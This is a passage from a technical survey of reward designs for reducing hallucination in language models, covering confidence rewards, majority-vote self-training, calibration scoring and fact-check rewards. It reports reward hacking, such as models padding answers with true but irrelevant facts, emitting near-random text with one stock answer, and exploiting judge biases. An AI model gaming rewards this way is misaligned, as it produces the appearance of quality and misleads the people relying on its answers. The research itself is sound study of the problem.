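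A judge's scores can also keep rising after an outside evaluator's scores begin to fall. In Wu and colleagues' Mistral experiments, PairRM scored every new round higher than the one before, whichever training method they used. Under GPT-4's evaluation, however, IPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% after the first round to 21.1% after the second and 20.1% after the third. Wu and colleagues attribute PairRM's favourable scores for IPO to its bias toward long answers. This is the overoptimization that theory predicts for a fixed judge, and it was visible only because the second evaluation corrected for length. No similar correction exists for plausible fabrications, which can be found only by checking the claims.

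Chen and colleagues' loop has a judge that changes every round without learning anything new. They start with a model that has been through one round of DPO and use the change in its probabilities as the score:

$$r_t(y\mid x) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_t(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\big]$$

An answer scores well if the previous round made it more probable. Putting this into the ideal update for one round gives

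$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}$$

Without the length penalty, each round ideally repeats the previous round's step. If the first round of DPO doubled the odds of the model inventing a prize, each later round would double them again. The method raised length-controlled win rates by 8.0 and 9.4 points on two models, which suggests that the original step was too small to capture all the gains in helpfulness available from the preference data. Repeating the step would also reinforce whatever the model learned from the data about facts, right or wrong.

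Chen and colleagues recognise that such a score is an imperfect guide. They mix some of the original preference pairs into each round to stop the model from forgetting what it knew at the start. Because these pairs come from UltraFeedback, they also bring back GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness, the loop's only assessment from outside the model of whether an answer is true.

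## Training on the model's own confidence

A confidence reward scores answers by how consistently the model gives them, instead of using a judge to rate their helpfulness. A model that names the same birthplace in 19 out of 20 attempts has probably learned it, while one that names a different town each time is probably guessing. The method needs no reference documents, so it is easy to repeat. But it reduces factual errors only while consistent answers tend to be true, and training can weaken that relationship.

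### From claims to confidence scores

Tian and colleagues built the best-known version, FactTune, for biographies and medical answers:

1. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, ten for a biography and six for a medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into atomic claims.
3. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
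4. A language model answers each question 20 times, with random sampling.
5. A program groups matching answers. The largest group's share of the 20 is the confidence score for the claim.
6. The average over all claims is the score of the whole answer.
7. Every two answers to a prompt with different scores form a preference pair, and DPO trains on all the pairs.

Suppose a short biography makes three claims, whose largest groups contain 19, 14 and 6 of the 20 sampled answers. The claims' confidence scores are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30, which average 0.65. Without the third claim, the biography would score 0.83. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving out low-confidence claims.

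The score depends on how the questions are worded. Tian and colleagues point out that "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split the answers between the cello and basketball, which would make a well-known fact look like a guess. The score also ignores whether the most common answer agrees with the claim. If a biography describes Yo-Yo Ma as a flautist and all 20 samples answer "cello", the false claim still gets the highest score. This may do little harm, because a model that answers "cello" every time will rarely call him a flautist.

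### Confidence compared with retrieval

The other version of FactTune replaces steps 3 to 5 with FActScore's Wikipedia check. Tian and colleagues trained both versions on 296 people and 150 medical conditions and tested them on 59 other people and 50 other conditions.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Precision | Medical answers: correct / incorrect claims | Precision |
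|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| + confidence pairs | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |
| + retrieval pairs | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Llama-1-7B, fine-tuned | 13.78 / 12.16 | 56.8% | 10.75 / 6.31 | 63.0% |
| + confidence pairs | 10.59 / 2.94 | 78.3% | 12.31 / 6.88 | 64.2% |
| + retrieval pairs | 14.81 / 3.75 | 81.2% | 10.88 / 4.50 | 70.7% |

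In the Llama-2 biographies, training on either confidence or retrieval pairs removed about 60% of the errors, but correct claims fell by 7% with confidence pairs and rose by 40% with retrieval pairs. The scoring rules suggest that confidence training discourages true claims that the model gives inconsistently. For example, if the model gives the right date in 6 of 20 attempts and different wrong dates in the others, the right date scores at most 0.3 for confidence but 1 when checked against Wikipedia.

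The medical gains were smaller, and with Llama-1 the confidence pairs raised the number of errors along with the number of correct claims. One possible reason is that the grouping program compares words, so "fatigue" and "tiredness" count as disagreement. The rise of 0.57 errors per answer is also small compared with the effect of changing the scorer's details. With 12 samples per question, variants that extracted claims or grouped answers differently gave between 4.78 and 6.16 errors. But confidence pairs also raised medical errors in Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through preference training, from 5.50 to 5.69 per answer. They cut its errors per biography from 6.41 to 4.84.

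Because FActScore was both the reward and the test for the retrieval version, Tian and colleagues hired people to check the retrieval-trained Llama-1 model, but they did not do the same for the confidence version. Human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The improvement was therefore real, though on medical questions it was 18 percentage points by human rating and 27 by FActScore.

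All of these experiments used one round of training and a frozen scorer. Llama-1-7B generated both the confidence samples and the answers in the preference pairs, even when the model being trained was Llama-2. Changes to the model during training therefore could not affect the scores, and Llama-2 was trained on an older model's confidence rather than its own.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, later reran the confidence version with far fewer training prompts and got less favourable results. Errors per biography rose from 12.65 to 16.16 on Llama-2-7B and from 16.92 to 21.33 on Llama-1-7B. Correct claims rose too, so precision hardly changed (40.5% to 42.7%, and 30.7% to 30.9%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the small number of prompts explains the discrepancy. They also started from a pretrained model with five example biographies in its prompt, instead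 of a fine-tuned model. The 60% reduction in errors therefore depends on details of the set-up.

### Asking the model to grade each claim

Zhang and colleagues developed an alternative that needs no repeated sampling. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score. The score depends on the claim itself, so "flute" and "cello" can get different scores.

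The untrained grader was overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions with known answers, using about 50,000 prompts based on Wikipedia and 32,500 from a collection of multiple-choice tests. The model answered each question several times, and a program labelled its answers right or wrong. The method is only partly self-evaluation because the grader was trained on outside facts, though not on labelled biographies.

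| Training | Llama-1-7B: correct / incorrect claims | FActScore | Llama-2-7B: correct / incorrect claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7.70 / 16.92 | 30.7 | 8.84 / 12.65 | 40.5 |
| DPO, untrained grader | 6.21 / 13.19 | 31.3 | 8.46 / 11.17 | 42.7 |
| DPO, trained grader | 8.54 / 13.49 | 38.3 | 12.12 / 14.44 | 46.5 |

The trained grader gave the highest precision on both models. It was a strict improvement on Llama-1, but on Llama-2 the biographies got longer and contained more errors than before. The untrained grader cut errors on both models but also lost some correct claims. As in FactTune, the researchers calculated the scores once, before a single round of DPO, so the grader was frozen.

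*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) compares individual facts across several answers to the same prompt and favours answers containing facts that recur. This method also selects its preference pairs before training. Across two models and two benchmarks, it scored an average of 1.95 points above a baseline trained with outside supervision, so retrieval does not always have the clear advantage it had in FactTune.

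### A frozen scorer in online training

A frozen scorer can also guide a long online run. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a model state the facts its pretrained version had already learned, and little else. The researchers sampled eight answers per prompt from the pretrained model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They used the results to build a checklist for each prompt, with about 11 important facts that the pretrained model had stated correctly, and a small reward model that estimates whether a claim is true.

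Both tools stayed fixed while Qwen2.5-14B trained for about 400 steps of GRPO. Checking Wikipedia beforehand also made the reward faster to compute, at about 127 seconds per step compared with 1,056 for FActScore. The table shows what each part of the reward contributed. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of questions that call for long factual answers. Recall uses a target of 32 supported claims, and the win rate is against the pretrained model.

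| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Model's own true/false verdicts | 52.0% | 56.7% | 49.8% | 8.6% |
| Truth estimates only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding only the estimated truth of the claims gave by far the highest precision, but recall fell by almost half. The model's own true/false verdicts had a similar effect, and on LongFact its answers shrank from about 39 supported claims to about 15. A confidence score encourages short, safe answers like these, and the checklist counteracts this by rewarding coverage. The combined reward raised precision without losing recall.

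In one example, an instruction-tuned version of the model gave the wrong birth date for the lawyer Amal Clooney and wrongly said she had a degree from Columbia. After training, it gave the correct date and university, New York University, in a much longer answer.

The frozen 14B reward model classified 83% of claims correctly on a balanced test, so about one in six verdicts was wrong, and the model being trained could exploit those errors at every step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tying a model to its earlier knowledge could reinforce earlier mistakes, and they rely on the Wikipedia check to limit this. They ran the factuality tests on the finished models, so the results do not show whether precision was still rising or had already peaked.

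They also tested a scorer that changes with the model. It rewards *self-certainty*, which is high when the model strongly favours particular next words. Training a fine-tuned 14B model with this reward raised FActScore from 48.7% to 52.7% and left recall on LongFact almost unchanged. A confidence reward that changes with the model can therefore help for a few hundred steps, even on long answers.

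### When the majority vote becomes the target

The longest runs with updated confidence come from mathematics, where a program can compare final answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per step. At each step, the latest version of the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote on the final answer determined the rewards.

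On two of three training sets, training on the model's own confidence worked as well as training on the correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy on other competition problems at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. With correct answers, accuracy kept rising slowly. DAPO has about 17,400 problems, so the peak came roughly halfway through the first pass, and repeated problems cannot explain the collapse.

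The reward jumped when accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the full reward because all 32 answers agree.

The worked example with a 60% and a 40% answer treats each question separately, so it does not predict this collapse. In practice, one set of parameters answers every question, and a single stock answer earns the reward on all of them. The convergence theorem of He and colleagues rules out this outcome by assuming that the majority answer to each question never changes.

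The simple theory works better on very small training sets. Shafayat and colleagues used the same reward to train a model on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. For nearly every problem, the model settled on a single answer. It then stopped changing, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers suggest that the constant supply of new problems in a large dataset pushes a model towards a stock answer.

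They also compared updated votes with frozen ones, which they collected once from the original model and used as fixed training labels. Training on the frozen votes stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on updated votes. A stock answer no longer earns a high reward because it disagrees with most of the stored labels. Updating the votes therefore added a risk of collapse and no clear benefit, although frozen votes also keep every wrong majority answer as a label.

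The collapse also occurs with confidence rewards other than majority voting. On a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues tried five confidence rewards, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, as the theory suggests. Rewarding low entropy, or little uncertainty about each next word, led to repetitive text. Accuracy declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. They also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for straying and the number of samples, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

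Several measures can delay the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy kept improving over several passes. They could select these problems without knowing any answers by choosing those with the largest initial majorities. They could also stop training when accuracy peaked, but finding the peak takes a small set of problems with known answers. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes a compromise between frozen and updated votes, in which a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the labels. Another safeguard activates when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey concludes that such measures reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

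Collapse also seems easier to prevent than to reverse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gradually changed a setting that encourages varied answers while training on 64 questions with a majority reward. A collapsed model recovered only at a higher setting than the one at which a healthy model collapsed.

Many of the votes are wrong from the start, so the early gains still need explaining. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in whole batches of problems. Errors in individual votes do the most harm if they push the model in the same direction, and otherwise they may largely cancel out. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training on any one of six problems that the model mostly got wrong still led it to solve two others correctly. A more consistent method of calculation can carry over to new problems even when a particular result is wrong.

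Arbitrary facts probably don't benefit in this way. A model that becomes more consistent in naming the wrong birthplace for one composer learns nothing about where another was born. Familiarity with the subject also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models with extensive mathematical pretraining could learn from rewards such as majority voting, while Llama models without it gained little that carried over to new problems. Models have had little training on obscure people and places, so the results from mathematics may well overstate how much repeated voting can improve the accuracy of biographies.

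### What happens to calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The result, the *expected calibration error*, is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

Rewarding agreement among a model's answers damages calibration because agreement can rise without accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on AIME 2024. With majority votes as labels, the majority's share of the answers rose much faster than with correct labels and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time, around step 125. The model had become consistent on problems it still got wrong, so its consistency was now a poor guide to which answers to trust.

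Other rewards can have this effect too. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on correct answers left Qwen3-4B well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and DPO made its calibration worse. The DPO result is weak evidence about preference training in general, because the rejected answer in every trivia pair was an empty string, which trains a model to favor any answer over none.

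A reward can instead pay for honest uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, an example of a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected result to someone who reports their true probability. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

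$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, claiming certainty earns 0.20 on average, claiming 30% earns 0.27, and claiming 60% earns 0.36. The reward also gives no incentive to choose a worse answer, because $p^2$ increases with $p$.

That last property does not hold for every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic score $c\log q + (1-c)\log(1-q)$ replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, receives an average reward of $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, receives 0, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer deliberately.

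Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the examples, so that the model often had too little information.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
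| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, adding the Brier score barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On unfamiliar tests, training on correctness alone made the model's calibration worse than before training, while the combined reward halved the error to 0.21. That is still large, so what the model learned about its own uncertainty only partly carried over to those tests.

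The confidence in this loop comes from the model being trained, but it is scored against an answer key. If the model's majority vote replaced the key, the same formula would reward the model for predicting its own vote. A model that gave the same wrong answer 99% of the time could then report 99% confidence and receive nearly the full reward.

The design of the reward matters even with an answer key. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a broader family of rewards, in which the bonus for a correct answer can vary with the stated confidence, and finds that models exploit the confidence term on practical datasets. It also describes a method better suited to biographies, in which the model states its confidence in each sentence and earns a reward based on whether a checker finds the sentence correct.

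A separate confidence estimator can become outdated as the model changes. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) refits the estimator to the latest model's answers, then uses it in the reward for the next round. Confidence estimates improved over the rounds, but switching too often between refitting the estimator and training the model produced smaller gains, apparently because the model had too little time to learn from the feedback.

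### Errors that the model repeats every time

One objection to confidence rewards is that asking the same question repeatedly cannot expose a mistake the model makes every time. A model that has learned the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck will repeat it in all 20 samples and receive the full reward.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, inconsistent errors become much rarer, while consistent ones stay as frequent or increase. All four kinds of error detector it tested had trouble with the consistent errors. Zhang and colleagues measured how often their grader scored a correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The untrained grader did so 80% of the time on everyday common sense, but only 51% of the time on TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%. Training on labelled answers raised these figures to 85% and 59%.

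Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple consistency reward that grouped a model's answers by meaning and favored those in the largest group. After training, the share of Llama-2-7B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 39.0% to 42.3%, but the share of false answers rose more, from 49.6% to 55.6%. Most of the non-answers, which count as truthful on the test, had disappeared, and nearly two false answers replaced them for every true one.

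Supporters of confidence rewards can argue that a method can be useful without catching every error. Invented birthdays and prizes tend to vary from one attempt to the next, and FactTune removed 60% of the errors in Llama-2's biographies without consulting a source. *Too Consistent to Detect* offers a partial remedy for the errors that remain. Different models often make different consistent errors, so the paper adds evidence from a second model's internal activity, which improved detection in all three model families tested. This should help least with popular misconceptions, which different models are likely to have learned from similar text.

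The reply is weaker if the loop keeps updating its scorer, because training can turn varied guesses into consistent errors. A scorer frozen before training still reflects the original disagreement among the guesses.

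## Training against external fact checks

Checking answers against retrieved documents can catch even an error that a model repeats in every sample, because the documents' content does not depend on the model. Such checks were too slow for most training loops, and FactTune ran its Wikipedia check only once. Several groups have since made checking fast enough to score new answers at every training step.

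### From documents to a reward

Much of this work builds on VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against search results. The original program takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues reduce this to less than five seconds by processing all the claims in parallel. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* saves time by collecting up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. During training, a model compares the whole answer with passages from those pages in a single call, without splitting it into claims.

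When relevant documents are missing, the two methods make opposite errors. VeriScore penalises true but obscure details, while the single-call method penalises only contradictions, so it doesn't penalise an invented prize that no page mentions. Stored pages probably make this problem worse, because the researchers found them by searching for an existing answer to the prompt, and a new answer may include other details.

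Splitting a response into claims causes errors too. If "She moved there with Emily in 1902" becomes a separate claim, nobody can tell who moved or where, so a true statement counts as unsupported. A splitter can also turn one sentence into several trivial claims, which inflates any reward based on the number of supported claims.

Mistaken verdicts do the most harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones at random. An answer with 50% precision then scores 55% on average, and one with 80% precision scores 76%. The gap shrinks, but the better answer still tends to score higher. Training can, however, exploit a consistent bias. In one version of the single-call method, the checker gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the model learned to write in the styles that the checker favoured.

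### Precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. Another model, Llama 4, wrote 7,000 training questions in the style of real user requests. For 3,000 of them, the team sampled ten answers from the model and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. The other 4,000 served for one pass of GRPO, with four answers per question and this reward:

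$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\,\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The last term equals $\mu$ if a judge, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The added 1 also penalizes very short answers, since one correct claim scores 0.5 and ten score 0.91. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant.

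The table gives averages over six benchmarks that test long factual answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

| Training | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
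| Fine-tuning, then DPO | – | – | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| GRPO: precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO: precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| GRPO: precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| GRPO: all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO: all three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

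Chen and colleagues chose the run that used the precision and relevance terms as their main model. Its answers contain 23% more supported claims than the starting model's and half as many unsupported ones, so it meets Tian and colleagues' definition of a strict improvement. The detail term had a weight of zero, so it did not contribute to this result.

Results differed widely between benchmarks. Detail hardly changed on LongFact (36.8 to 37.2 supported claims) but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory, the hardest benchmark. Factory was also the only benchmark on which the main model won fewer than half of its comparisons (47.1%), so some of the added claims there may have been irrelevant.

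DPO reached almost the same precision as the main GRPO model but had a much lower win rate. Online training explains only part of that gap. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision alone, with a limit on how much their lengths could differ, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone. That run had a win rate of 43.5%, about 6 points higher than DPO's 37.8%. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by another 11 points.

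### Raising the score with true statements

The run with the highest precision had one of the lowest win rates. When the reward measured precision and detail but not relevance, the model learned to add true, general statements that had little to do with the question.

Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The reply had high precision and plenty of detail, but it did not mention that Wildes had defended John Lennon against deportation.

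This kind of reward hacking can happen even when the fact checker makes no mistakes. An extra claim raises precision whenever its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision, and general facts are almost always supported. That also explains why the detail term increased precision.

For example, an answer with 20 supported claims out of 40 scores 20/41, or 0.49, for precision. Adding ten true but irrelevant facts raises this to 30/51, or 0.59. If the padding makes the answer lose a comparison it would otherwise have won, it also loses the 0.1 for relevance, which almost cancels the gain. With a detail weight of 0.1, the ten facts add another 0.04, so padding increases the total reward even if the answer loses the comparison. In the experiment, the win rate fell below 50% at this weight.

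The answers and the reasoning before them both grew sharply early in training, then levelled off.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Another way to discourage padding is to score the answer as a whole instead of giving credit for each claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives an answer a reward of 1 if the checker finds no contradiction with the documents and 0 if it finds any. The paper compares this binary reward with rewards from a helpfulness judge and from VeriScore, using the same models and prompts. This is the most direct comparison available of helpfulness and factuality rewards in online training.

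The first four columns show the percentage of claims that are wrong on the two long-form tests and the percentage of questions answered incorrectly on the two short ones. WildHallucinations covers people, places and things that come up in real chatbot conversations, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval win rate |
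|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7% |
| GRPO, helpfulness judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0% |
| DPO, VeriScore pairs | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9% |

Training on the helpfulness judge's scores raised the error rate in long answers, and the researchers found the same result when they repeated the comparison on the smaller Qwen3-4B. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training on either of the two fact-checking rewards greatly reduced errors.

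After training with the binary reward, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), while false claims fell by about 16.

The reward does not discourage the model from leaving out true claims, because adding a claim can never raise an answer's chance of passing. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. Only the penalty for straying from the original model discourages it from dropping claims. In one set of runs, a penalty weight of 0.001 was too weak, and the model wrote very short, uninformative answers until the researchers tripled the weight. The safe value probably depends on the model, since the final 8B version used 0.001 without this problem.

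The low AlpacaEval score under VeriScore fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose model also lost comparisons when its reward lacked a relevance term. The VeriScore run here apparently had no relevance term, so it does not show that a binary reward is better than Chen and colleagues' full formula. The researchers stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps because the model's general abilities were deteriorating, while training with the binary reward typically continued for 2,000.

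The binary reward has a weakness with obscure subjects. If all eight sampled answers contain an error, they all score 0, and the prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

### Checklists of what an answer should contain

A reward can also specify which facts belong in an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had two language models list the required and optional points for each of 4,000 prompts, and a third model merge the lists into a *rubric*. Their best-balanced reward is

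$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$$

$G$ is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. $C$ measures how much of the rubric the answer covers, and optional points count only if the answer covers all the required ones. $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Because the terms are added together, an answer with one unsupported sentence still earns credit for its content.

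In the table, "fully supported" is the share of answers in which every factual sentence has support, averaged over four benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks supply a document and others test the model's memory.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: fully supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
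| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

Rewarding support alone produced shorter answers that left out much of what the rubric required. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones. With the Qwen model, runs using different rewards diverged within about the first hundred steps. Support rose fastest when the reward measured only support, while the rubric-only reward raised coverage and lowered support.

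The all-or-nothing measure exaggerates these differences, because a longer answer has more chances to fail. If sentences succeeded or failed independently, a DeepSeek model that averages 19.4 factual sentences per answer and has a 20.6% success rate would have support for about 92.2% of its sentences. Training on support alone would raise that figure only to 92.5%, which suggests that almost the whole gain came from writing less. The figure would be 94.7% with the rubric and relevance terms added, and 94.6% with the rubric alone. Independence is a crude assumption, and the averages mix different tasks, but Wang and colleagues also observed that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the other measures.

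Whichever reward the Qwen model was trained with, fewer than 1% of the biographies it then wrote from memory were fully supported. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of knowledge about the people, which their training prompts could not supply.

### Scoring individual statements

The rewards described so far give one number to a whole answer, so training pushes every word in it in the same direction. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards individual statements. In its method, RLFH, the model being trained splits its own answer into statements, compares each with Wikipedia passages, and labels it correct, wrong or unclear, with separate labels for hedged statements. It also rates each statement's importance from 1 to 5. True statements get a positive reward, and false or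 unverifiable ones get a negative reward. The reward is scaled by importance and applied at the statement's last word. A separate bonus for informative sentences discourages very short answers.

The model judges itself here, but it can read a text instead of relying on its memory. This let Wen and colleagues test whether the judge should change with the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different judges on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to score biographies.

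| Judge during training | Correct / incorrect claims | Prompts answered | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.6 / 12.5 | 84% | 48.7 |
| The model itself, updated throughout | 17.3 / 11.0 | 79% | 55.8 |
| Frozen Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1 / 8.9 | 83% | 57.5 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 / 2.8 | 96% | 57.1 |
| Frozen DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.7 / 2.6 | 97% | 52.0 |

Updating the judge made little difference to accuracy. The frozen copy did slightly better on biographies, while the updated judge had a small lead on the average of three benchmarks (68.6 to 67.5). When training Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were equal. The choice of judge had a much larger effect on detail. Two models in the table have nearly the same FActScore, but one writes 15 correct claims per biography and the other 7.

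Some of the improvement came from abstention. Training Qwen2.5-7B on its own verdicts reduced the share of biography prompts it answered from 73% to 59%. Errors per biography fell from 23.1 to 15.5, and correct claims fell from 20.9 to 17.5.

Scoring each statement worked better than giving the whole answer one combined score. The average FActScore for Llama rose from 63.9 before training to 64.7 with one score per answer, 66.9 with one per sentence and 68.6 with one per statement.

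Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, apply a similar idea to the reasoning that precedes an answer. A small checking model gives each sentence 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Their method, FSPO, adds the average of these scores to the reward for a correct final answer. It also reverses the direction of training for individual sentences. Training makes a contradicted sentence less likely even if the answer scores above its group's average, and a supported sentence more likely even if the answer scores below it.

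External fact checks provide a training signal even when every final answer in a group is wrong. Li and Ng show that a model that always gives the same wrong answer will keep giving it under a right-or-wrong reward, because it never samples an answer that is rewarded. Their wider theory is that the search for rewards keeps the model's output random, which causes hallucination, but they argue for this more than they prove it.

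Training Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO for one pass over 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions raised its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%. On a HaluEval test in which the model must pick the true answer from two, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% and was still improving late in training. FSPO stayed ahead of ordinary GRPO throughout training, with answers of similar length. Runs with 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions did worse on HaluEval than the run with 2,000. Neither test measures invented details in long answers.

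### Correcting the preference data

A cheaper approach corrects the preference pairs and leaves the DPO loop unchanged. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label the answers in an existing preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. They also added pairs with planted errors, bringing the total to 45,000 pairs, and trained for a single round.

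When only the rejected answer is hallucinated, the loss includes a margin $\lambda$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\lambda\,]\big)$$

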